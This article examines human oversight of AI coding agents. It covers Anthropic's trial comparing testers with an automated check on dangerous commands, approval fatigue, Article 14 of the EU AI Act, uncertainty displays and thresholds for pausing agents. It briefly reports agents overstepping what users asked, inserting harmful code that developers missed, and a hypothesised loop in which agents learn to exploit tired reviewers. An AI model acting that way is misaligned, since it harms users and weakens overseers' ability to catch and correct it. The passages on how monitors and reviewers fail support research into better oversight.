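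Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

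Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, and the remaining figures follow from the totals:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using the testers as a second layer of protection, to catch what the automated check missed, would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of them. They would have refused about 16 if they had been as good at spotting these as the rest. Some commands were probably harder for both the check and the testers to recognise, and two imperfect reviewers give less protection than their separate scores suggest if they miss the same things.

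### How far to trust the trial

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted someone's files. A developer protecting a real database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than people usually are.

Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the trial can't show whether someone who missed it would have caught the next one. The trial also scored only whether dangerous commands were stopped, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated check stopped safe commands in the trial. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped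 what their users wanted. With so few cases of overstepping, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But it conceded in the earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and in the August announcement it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

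Evidence from real use agrees with the trial but is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Outside research makes the low detection rate more believable. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted harmful code. An explicit warning from a monitoring system seems to have helped, but 56% still accepted the code when the warning was displayed.

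### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person is asked to approve many routine actions. In Anthropic's trial, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did not get worse as sessions went on. Anthropic does not say how many testers saw the dangerous command late, or whether its timing was random. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth before the dangerous command appeared, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

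Even taken at face value, the fall explains only a small part of the problem. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early, before many prompts had accumulated, so they would still have missed most of them if breaks or shorter sessions had kept everyone at that early level. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of approving, and others may not have understood what they were reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports about agents and files, supports both explanations. It attributes 105 of the incidents partly to weaknesses in user review. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave a command without making its effect clear (some reports had both problems).

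Anthropic's most quoted figure, that users approve 97% of permission prompts, is poor evidence of fatigue on its own. If one request in 500 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.8%. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual prompts. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate does not show that they are better at spotting danger when they review plans.

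In the trial, people became less careful in calm conditions, probably because nearly every earlier request had been safe. This is habituation, which differs from stress and sleep loss. In the space-capsule simulation, too, some of the rested students checked less carefully, while the sleep-deprived ones did not. An overseer jolted by an alarm might read the next prompt more carefully than a bored one, or might be too preoccupied to take it in. Researchers are only starting to study this. RC Trust's *What happens to human oversight when AI Acts more and more Independently?* announces a doctoral project, begun in November 2026, on how fatigue, time pressure and excessive trust affect people who oversee AI agents.

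### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the damage outlasts a single session. In their view, an agent's users have to pursue their own goals while also judging each step for safety, and the agent produces more material than anyone can follow, so users cope by approving quickly. Over time, they practise the underlying work less and lose the knowledge and critical habits they would need to catch a mistake.

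AI agents may also create a feedback loop. Companies may train or evaluate agents partly on whether people approve of what they do. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careful review even rarer. This could happen without any developer intending it, whenever a company treats an approval as proof that someone checked.

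The evidence for these steps varies a great deal. The interviews and reading-speed figures provide good support for the claim that agents produce more than people can follow. Anthropic's trial directly supports the claim that scrutiny falls during a session, with the reservations above. Oversight can also fail when people check actively. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others. A company that measured how busy these people were, or asked how sure they felt, would have learned little about whether they had caught anything.

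There is much less evidence that bad sessions lead to a lasting loss of ability. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research about other kinds of automation, developers' own reports, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. The studies they describe do not track overseers of agents over months to see whether they catch fewer errors. Padmakumar's study of freelance developers linked heavier reliance on AI to poorer understanding, but only over a few hours' work.

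Usage data don't clearly show how well people oversee AI agents. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure passed 40% by around 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same research that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. These users may have become less vigilant, or they may have stopped reading routine requests in order to watch for signs of trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

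The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They cite evidence that people prefer and trust AI models that agree with them, which makes the loop plausible, but they give no example of a deployed agent that has learned to exploit tired reviewers.

They consider the objection that users will adapt to agents, as people did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to expect it to fail. Other studies support their answer to a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a planning tool and a dashboard for their agents. The developers finished tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak, but did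 not feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect an agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. A missed error could trigger a break or retraining, and overseers would get some practice with quick feedback. The researchers acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse it to judge performance.

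### Would fewer, larger decisions help?

If people stop reading after dozens of small requests, agents could ask them less often and about more important things. Suppose the agent moving the customer records is about to delete 12,000 of them. It could request approval for each of 60 batches of 200, but the overseer might be approving them without reading by the time a batch of irreplaceable records came up. A single request stating that 600 of the 12,000 have no copy is easier to judge, if the statement is accurate.

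No published experiment seems to have compared these two arrangements directly, but one comes close. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI system allowed eight safe actions and left the other ten for the participants to decide, including all seven that overstepped. A third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

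| | Average number of prompts | Overstepping actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| AI system filters the prompts | 10.0 | 54% |
| User writes standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The second group saw every overstepping action and got fewer prompts about safe ones, but blocked no more overstepping actions than the first group. The third group did worst, mainly because people set 81% of their rules to "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions when asked. They may have felt that writing rules had already protected them, but Yan did not test this.

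The experiment was probably too short to show the benefit of fewer prompts, though. People who approved every action spent a little over two minutes on all 18, so there was little fatigue to relieve. They also blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The assistant's requests were in plain language and seven of the 18 overstepped, so people could understand the requests and had a reason to stay alert. Some overstepping actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, were also more annoying than dangerous.

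Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on how to improve each decision in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They studied actions that look harmless alone but break the user's instructions when combined with earlier steps. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent fills a file with raw invoices and then asks to send it to the auditor. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

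People approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% when they could also read the user's original instructions and a full log of events, and 24% with an interface that stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. The last improvement is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the log and this interface was 7.9 percentage points, but the data were compatible with anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 92% with the ordinary prompt to 86%.

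These people made as many decisions as those with ordinary prompts, but took longer over them, with a median of 33 seconds instead of 16. At that rate, an overseer with 100 requests a day would need about 55 minutes instead of 27. If only ten of the 100 could do lasting damage, reviewing those ten properly would take less than six minutes. The best argument for fewer, larger decisions is that they leave time to give people the evidence. This depends on a person or system correctly choosing the ten.

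In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. This result concerns speed rather than danger, but a review at the end also comes too late to stop an action that can't be undone. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites another comparison, in which the choice of oversight strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. An organisation might therefore gain more by limiting what an agent can do than by changing how people approve its actions.

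### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must also enable overseers to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, and stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision. It qualifies these duties with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". An agent that copies customer records would not usually count as high-risk.

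The duties do not apply yet. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria*, they were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. An online edition of *Article 14* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

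Knowing about automation bias may not do much to prevent it. Skitka warned students that the aid could be wrong, and they still followed most of its bad instructions. A provider could warn overseers about automation bias, in a manual or on the screen, and they might still catch only one dangerous command in seven. Regulators and courts would then have to decide whether people were overseeing the system "effectively", and the article sets no detection rate.

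## Does showing uncertainty help people under pressure?

Displaying an AI's uncertainty is meant to help an overseer see which of its assessments to doubt, which a general warning that the AI can be wrong does not do. If the AI reports high confidence about most deletions and low confidence about a few, an overseer with little time can accept the high-confidence assessments and check the others. For this to work, most of the low-confidence assessments have to be wrong, and the overseer has to notice them and be able to check them.

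Most of the evidence comes from volunteers who answered questions with no tight deadline and had no system to supervise. A few experiments gave people only seconds to respond, and in some of these they managed simulated vehicles. None of them set out to induce acute stress, so claims about frightened overseers are inferences.

### Seven formats

An AI can express the same doubt in several ways, and each leaves the overseer with a different job.

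| Format | Example | What the overseer must do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "15% chance of harm" | Weigh the chance against the cost of a mistake | The figure may be wrong, or look more exact than it is |
| Natural frequency | "15 in 100 cases like this were harmful" | Judge whether this case resembles the others | The past cases may be a poor match |
| Range | "200 to 900 records have no copy" | Check whether the same action suits both ends | People may look at only one end |
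| Graded alarm | "Possible" or "probable" data loss | Match the grade to a response | People may ignore the lower grade |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but these look like duplicates" | Guess how much doubt the words express | People read similar words differently |
| Competing hypotheses | Duplicates, malfunction or intruder | Find evidence that separates them | The true explanation may be missing |
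| Reasons for and against | Two lists of evidence | Weigh the reasons and check the important ones | The lists may replace the person's own search |

A probability is useful because people can weigh it against their own costs. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, 354 students played the role of a company that treats roads against ice, at $1,000 a day. If an untreated icy road would cost the company $5,000, treatment is worth the money whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. A warning without a probability doesn't give that chance, so a company with different costs can't adjust. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment supported including the probability.

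Weighing a probability against a possible loss takes working memory, which acute stress tends to impair. A natural frequency makes clear which cases the figure describes, but people still have to do the weighing. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, told people that a model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar individuals, because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. They rounded to the nearest tenth, so a confidence of 96% would become "10 times out of 10". This rounding is harmless in a guessing game, but it would hide a 4% risk of permanent loss from an overseer whose decision depends on it.

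Verbal hedges need no arithmetic, but people can interpret similar phrases very differently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's", although many speakers would use these two phrases interchangeably. All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact gap between the two phrases is uncertain.

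### When 90% means 70%

An AI is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Out of 100 deletions that it rates 90% likely to be harmless, about 90 should be harmless. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a miscalibrated model that predicts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time.

Suppose the AI watching the customer records has the same fault, and that losing the records is five times as bad as pausing the agent. The overseer should pause whenever the risk of harm is above 20%. The display shows a 10% risk, so the overseer lets the agent run, but the true risk is 30%. Over 100 such alarms, letting the agent run would lead to about 30 losses, which are as bad as 150 pauses. An overseer with no display, who knew only that about three in ten alarms were real, would pause all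 100 times, so the confident display is worse than none. The display does no damage if both figures lead to the same action. For example, if the loss were 20 times as bad as a pause, a risk of either 10% or 30% would justify pausing.

Errors of this size are realistic. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave its choices an average probability of 97% but was right only 53% of the time. When the researchers instead asked the model to distribute probability across all the pieces, its average confidence in its choice fell to 55%.

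As well as being well calibrated, an AI has to discriminate, meaning that it should be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An AI that is right 53% of the time and attaches "53%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no help in finding its mistakes. For a random pair of one correct and one wrong placement, GPT-4.1's stated belief would be higher for the correct one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

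The models' confidence was least informative when several pieces looked alike. Adding lookalikes made three models, including the more recent GPT-5.5, much less accurate but barely increased their stated uncertainty. They tended to choose one lookalike almost as confidently as they would have chosen the right piece. If such a model listed competing hypotheses, it would give one wrong answer a high probability instead of dividing the probability among the candidates. An overseer could face the same problem when two different customers share a name and the AI confidently treats them as duplicates.

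People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated AI if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right. Participants saw only the AI's confidence and were told the answer each time. With an overconfident AI, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten, close to the 18% for people with an AI whose confidence was not shifted up or down. But when high confidence was a sign of error, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

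These volunteers needed dozens of immediate answers to make the correction, so an overseer who sees only a few serious mistakes a year can't make it. The AI's developer or the employer therefore has to test the AI's calibration before an overseer relies on it.

### Do confidence scores improve decisions?

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, each person could switch to the model's. Some participants also saw how confident the model was, and its confidence was well calibrated. Those who saw the model's confidence switched more often when it was above 80%, as they should have, but their final predictions were no more accurate than those of participants who didn't see it.

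Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that the people and the model found the same cases difficult. People working alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, which did better at every level of confidence. People had good reason to be wary when the score was low, but they had no better answer than the model's. The overseer of the customer records can check the number of distinct customers, which the AI may have misread or never used. A confidence score is more useful to someone who can make such a check.

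Better calibration may also change little if the original error was small. Nizri and colleagues gave each of 150 people rain forecasts from one of five systems and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration reduced the average error in the original model's probabilities from about nine percentage points to less than one. It did not change how much people said they trusted the model, and the researchers considered calibration insufficient on its own.

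They proposed adjusting the calibrated probabilities for the way people perceive them. Under the formula they used, people treat a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, so the display should exaggerate high probabilities. With this adjustment, people followed the forecasts more closely in their decisions, both for rain and in a second experiment on loans. But people can follow a forecast closely and still decide badly, and an exaggerated figure would mislead an overseer who takes it literally or enters it into a calculation.

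Language models produce long answers, so a display can also show uncertainty for separate parts of an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people answering hard medical questions. The AI's answers were wrong half the time. Accuracy was 66% with no uncertainty display, 62% with one score for the whole answer, 65% with a score for each reason for and against, and 65% with shading on uncertain words. These differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Word shading increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The scores came from the model and were probably overconfident, which would limit their value in any format.

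*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier medical research in which AI advice led to more accurate diagnoses when it included confidence scores. In the paper's own experiment, however, confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer.

It is still unclear whether ranges work better than single figures. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people planning nurses' shifts were less confident in their decisions when a forecast showed its uncertainty than when it did not. Earlier studies had found that displaying a prediction interval (a range likely to contain the outcome) increased confidence. Neither result shows which display leads to better schedules, because participants' confidence was not significantly related to their performance.

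### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim et al., 2024) tested verbal hedges on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw AI answers, half of them wrong, and could also search the web. In some answers, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" or an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

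| | All questions correct | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges from the AI significantly improved people's overall accuracy. Almost all of the gain came on questions the AI got wrong, although Kim and colleagues treat that breakdown as exploratory. On those questions, the hedges recovered only about half of the accuracy people lost by using the AI, and people with no AI still did far better. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, with average ratings of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges.

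The puzzle experiment shows how much depends on where the hedges fall. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves by the AI and asked whether they would accept each one. Most could not see the board. The researchers varied what the AI's message contained:

| What people saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
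| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedges helped greatly when the researchers used the answer key to place them on about half of the wrong moves, but no real system has an answer key. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the placement, the hedges did more harm than good, cutting acceptance of wrong moves by seven percentage points and acceptance of correct moves by 18, compared with the description alone. On the moves in this study, GPT-4.1's stated belief distinguished right from wrong no better than chance.

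People accepted the fewest wrong moves when they could see the board, even though the AI expressed no doubt. They also rejected more correct moves, but seeing what the AI had done still worked about as well as hedging based on perfect information. For an overseer, the equivalent of seeing the board would be seeing the deleted records or a plain description of them.

Hedges that language models add unprompted are also a weak signal. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models were wrong in 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged ones, so a hedge is a reason to check. But an overseer who checked only the hedged answers would miss 75% of the mistakes.

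The user's emotional state may also affect how much uncertainty an AI expresses. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user's words sounded anxious. If that holds for AI advisers in general, an overseer who types questions in a panic could get less information about uncertainty than a calm one.

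### When reasons replace checking

In Villavicencio's experiment, participants checked the AI's answers less when they saw a list of reasons for and against, with an uncertainty score for each reason, even though such a list should help people see what could make an assessment wrong. They opened the links supplied with the AI's answer on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for participants who saw no uncertainty. They also searched the web less often (25% compared with 34%). One explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

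This is automation bias in the narrow sense. The same model wrote the answer, the objections and the scores, so the list could omit whatever the model had overlooked. Checking less did not make people less accurate in this experiment, perhaps because the questions were hard to settle by searching. Checking less would matter more for an overseer who could settle the question by opening the record count.

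Explanations that only support the AI's answer have done little better. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made them more confident but not more accurate (48.8%). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on the AI largely when its prediction was wrong. Explaining the AI's uncertainty instead of its answer may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 both with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and with no explanation.

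### What survives a deadline?

Some of the best evidence on deadlines comes from a series of Australian experiments in which people choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. An automated adviser recommends one, and participants can accept or reject the advice. In these experiments, transparency means showing how the adviser reached its recommendation. For example, bar graphs show which conditions, such as rain, were included in the calculation, so an attentive person can notice when one was left out.

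Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. Greater transparency improved accuracy overall, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline. The researchers conclude that time pressure can affect how people process even highly transparent information. In a later experiment on a very similar task, people working without advice took about 14 seconds on average, so many of those given 12 would not have had time to work out the answer themselves.

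That later experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), tested confidence labels. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission and advice that was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, the advice was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% accuracy, and those figures were exact.

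Even these perfectly calibrated labels had no overall effect on accuracy, time, workload or trust. When advice was labelled "highly confident", the students accepted more correct recommendations (91% compared with 87%) but rejected fewer wrong ones (64% compared with 74%), and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The labels also had little room to improve accuracy. Students working alone in training had been right about 83% of the time. If they had always followed "highly confident" advice and otherwise relied on themselves, they would have been right about 86 or 87% of the time, assuming that missions with and without such advice were equally hard for them. Their actual accuracy was about 85% with the labels and 84% without. A label could help more if the person's own judgment were much better than the AI's uncertain advice.

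Transparency helped in this experiment, mainly by making people more likely to accept good advice. They accepted about 91% of correct recommendations, up from about 86%, but rejected wrong ones at almost the same rate (72% and 73%). They also made decisions about a second faster. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, transparency usually helps people use advice better while adding little or no time, but some studies have found no benefit or a harmful bias towards agreeing.

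*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, tested showing people the extra information with and without a recommendation. People seemed to study the information more closely when there was no recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when there was one, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The result is evidence against simply removing the machine's recommendation, at least when people have to combine several figures quickly.

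### Do graded alarms help?

A graded alarm takes less reading than a graph. Designers usually set an alarm to go off on weak evidence when missing a danger would do great harm, which leads to many false alarms. Grades are meant to reduce this problem by separating a possible danger from a probable one.

Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, ran four experiments with a cockpit display that warned of possible collisions. Participants watched for conflicts while doing a tracking task or a memory task. Alarms that went off more readily made people worse at those other tasks, and adding a middle level of alert did not eliminate this effect. One plausible reason is that even a mild alert interrupts, so an overseer who looks up from one agent to read "possible data loss" about another still loses their place.

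Showing uncertainty helped more in other studies. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which graded alarms worked better than on-off ones, presumably because people could judge more accurately when to respond. They also describe a study of pilots deciding how to deal with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them made it a rule to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. This rule is quick to apply, but it wastes information by treating a graded signal as an on-off one.

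### Making people think first

Designers can also make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that these measures may reduce over-reliance but require more effort.

A deadline can increase people's reliance on an automated aid even when they make their own decision first. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, then saw a facial recognition system's decision and could revise their own. They did so on 17.7% of trials under high time pressure and 14.8% under low time pressure. The greater reliance was not necessarily a mistake, since it was accompanied by gains in accuracy. This is also consistent with the luggage-screening result, in which an aid made up for time pressure when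 its advice came after the person's own inspection.

People also need enough time and knowledge to form a useful view. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) found in experiments that non-experts' over-reliance on AI was worst for difficult decisions and grew with repeated use. Explanations reduced it for easy decisions but not for hard ones. Zhang concludes from separate work with pilots, on choosing where to divert a flight, that AI should support the earlier stages of a decision and offer a recommendation only towards the end.

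Holding back the AI's assessment for 20 seconds adds 33 minutes to a day with 100 routine requests. Overseers who find the wait annoying may enter any answer to get past it, and the record would then contain a first judgment they hadn't really made.

### Does uncertainty paralyse people?

Some designers may prefer to hide uncertainty in an emergency because they think a frightened person needs a clear instruction. Several results partly support them. The nurse-scheduling participants lost confidence and were frustrated specifically by the uncertainty display. Participants in Villavicencio's study also became less sure of their own answers when they saw a score for the whole answer or for each reason. Kim's participants spent about 23 seconds longer on answers with impersonal hedges than on unhedged ones (2.23 minutes versus 1.84). Students in the vehicle experiment took 12.0 seconds to reach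 a correct decision on "somewhat confident" advice, compared with 10.3 on "highly confident" advice, and rated the work as harder.

But feeling less sure or taking longer is different from failing to decide. The display is supposed to make people spend longer on doubtful advice, and the students made up that time on other decisions. Their correct decisions took 11.1 seconds on average with the labels and 11.3 without. The experiment also counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer, so frequent failures to decide should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy did not fall. Villavicencio and colleagues also found no difference in completion time between their displays.

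This is reasonable evidence that a simple label doesn't stop a calm person from deciding within 25 seconds, but much weaker evidence about someone under threat. In the experiments on stress, soldiers threatened with electric shocks decided sooner and with less confidence, while people with higher cortisol were more likely to run out of time on puzzles. A stressed overseer who sees "60%" might therefore act too quickly or not at all. To find out, researchers could repeat the vehicle experiment with the same labels after a stressful procedure, and count missed deadlines separately from wrong choices.

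Indecision also does more harm when the agent keeps running unless someone intervenes, because an overseer who freezes for two minutes lets the deletions become permanent. If the agent instead pauses until someone approves, the same hesitation only causes a delay, and the case for hiding the AI's uncertainty is much weaker.

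## What should an overseer's display show?

An overseer who sees an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real and how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A second AI system, the monitor, flags 90 of the harmful actions (90%) and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones (5%). Because harmless actions are so much more common, only 90 of the monitor's 585 flags, or about 15%, are for harmful actions.

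One of the flags concerns the agent deleting customer records. A simple display would put a red "danger" label next to the agent's name. A more informative one might read:

- About 15 in 100 flags like this one are real.
- For: the agent is deleting records faster than it did in testing.
- Against: removing duplicates is on its list of tasks.
- To settle it: check whether there are still 40,000 distinct customers (ten seconds).

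An overseer who sees only the red label can't tell a 15% risk from a 90% one. An overseer who believes the label might shut down the whole customer service, while one who has seen many false alarms might ignore it.

### When is it worth acting?

Let c be the cost of acting needlessly, L the cost of failing to act when the harm is real, and p the probability of harm. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and not acting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper when

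p > c ÷ (c + L).

Suppose losing the records counts as 50 units of harm, a needless pause as 1 and a needless shutdown as 20. A pause is worthwhile when the probability of losing the records is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. A shutdown is worthwhile only above 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%. At 15%, the overseer should pause the agent and investigate.

The difference is large over all 585 flags, assuming that a pause or a shutdown always prevents the harm:

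| Response to every flag | Cost of needless action | Cost of harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Pause the agent | 495 | 0 | 495 |
| Shut down the service | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |

Shutting down at every flag costs more than twice as much as ignoring them all, so a label that frightens overseers into shutdowns could do more damage than having no monitor.

The formula includes the cost of an action only when the action was unnecessary. A company that also counts the cost of justified pauses and shutdowns should use c ÷ L, which gives thresholds of 2% and 40%. The overseer should still pause at 15%, which lies between them.

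The overseer can then use the ten-second check to decide what to do next. Suppose the number of distinct customers falls in 81 of the 90 real cases and in 25 of the 495 false alarms, since customers sometimes close their accounts. If the number has fallen, the probability of harm is 81 ÷ 106, or 76%, and the overseer should shut down the service. If it has not, the probability is 9 ÷ 479, or 1.9%, which is just below the threshold for a pause, so the overseer can let the agent continue. Pointing the overseer to this one check is more useful than listing ten facts that would leave the probability near 15%.

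The 15% also depends on how often the agents do harm. If a better agent took only 10 harmful actions in 10,000, the same monitor would raise about 9 real flags and 500 false ones, so only 1.8% of flags would be real. Even a pause would then cost more than it saved. The company therefore has to recalculate this percentage whenever it changes the agent or gives it different work.

### Reversible steps and costly delays

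An overseer who can only shut down the service or do nothing has two bad options at 15%. A pause gives them a third option and lets them compare the record counts without a countdown. It would probably also make the decision less frightening, though this is an inference.

Designers can create reversible options before any alarm goes off. If the company kept deleted records recoverable for a day, the harm from wrongly letting the agent continue might fall from 50 units to 5. The threshold for a pause would rise to 1 ÷ 6, or 17%, and the overseer could leave the agent running while checking the flag.

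*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when an agent's next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its usual scope. It also recommends a way to pause the agent or take over, so that events do not move faster than people can correct them. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) adds that people should have a simple way to undo both the system's actions and their own interventions, and should always be able to see who is in control. It acknowledges that no empirical studies had derived such requirements.

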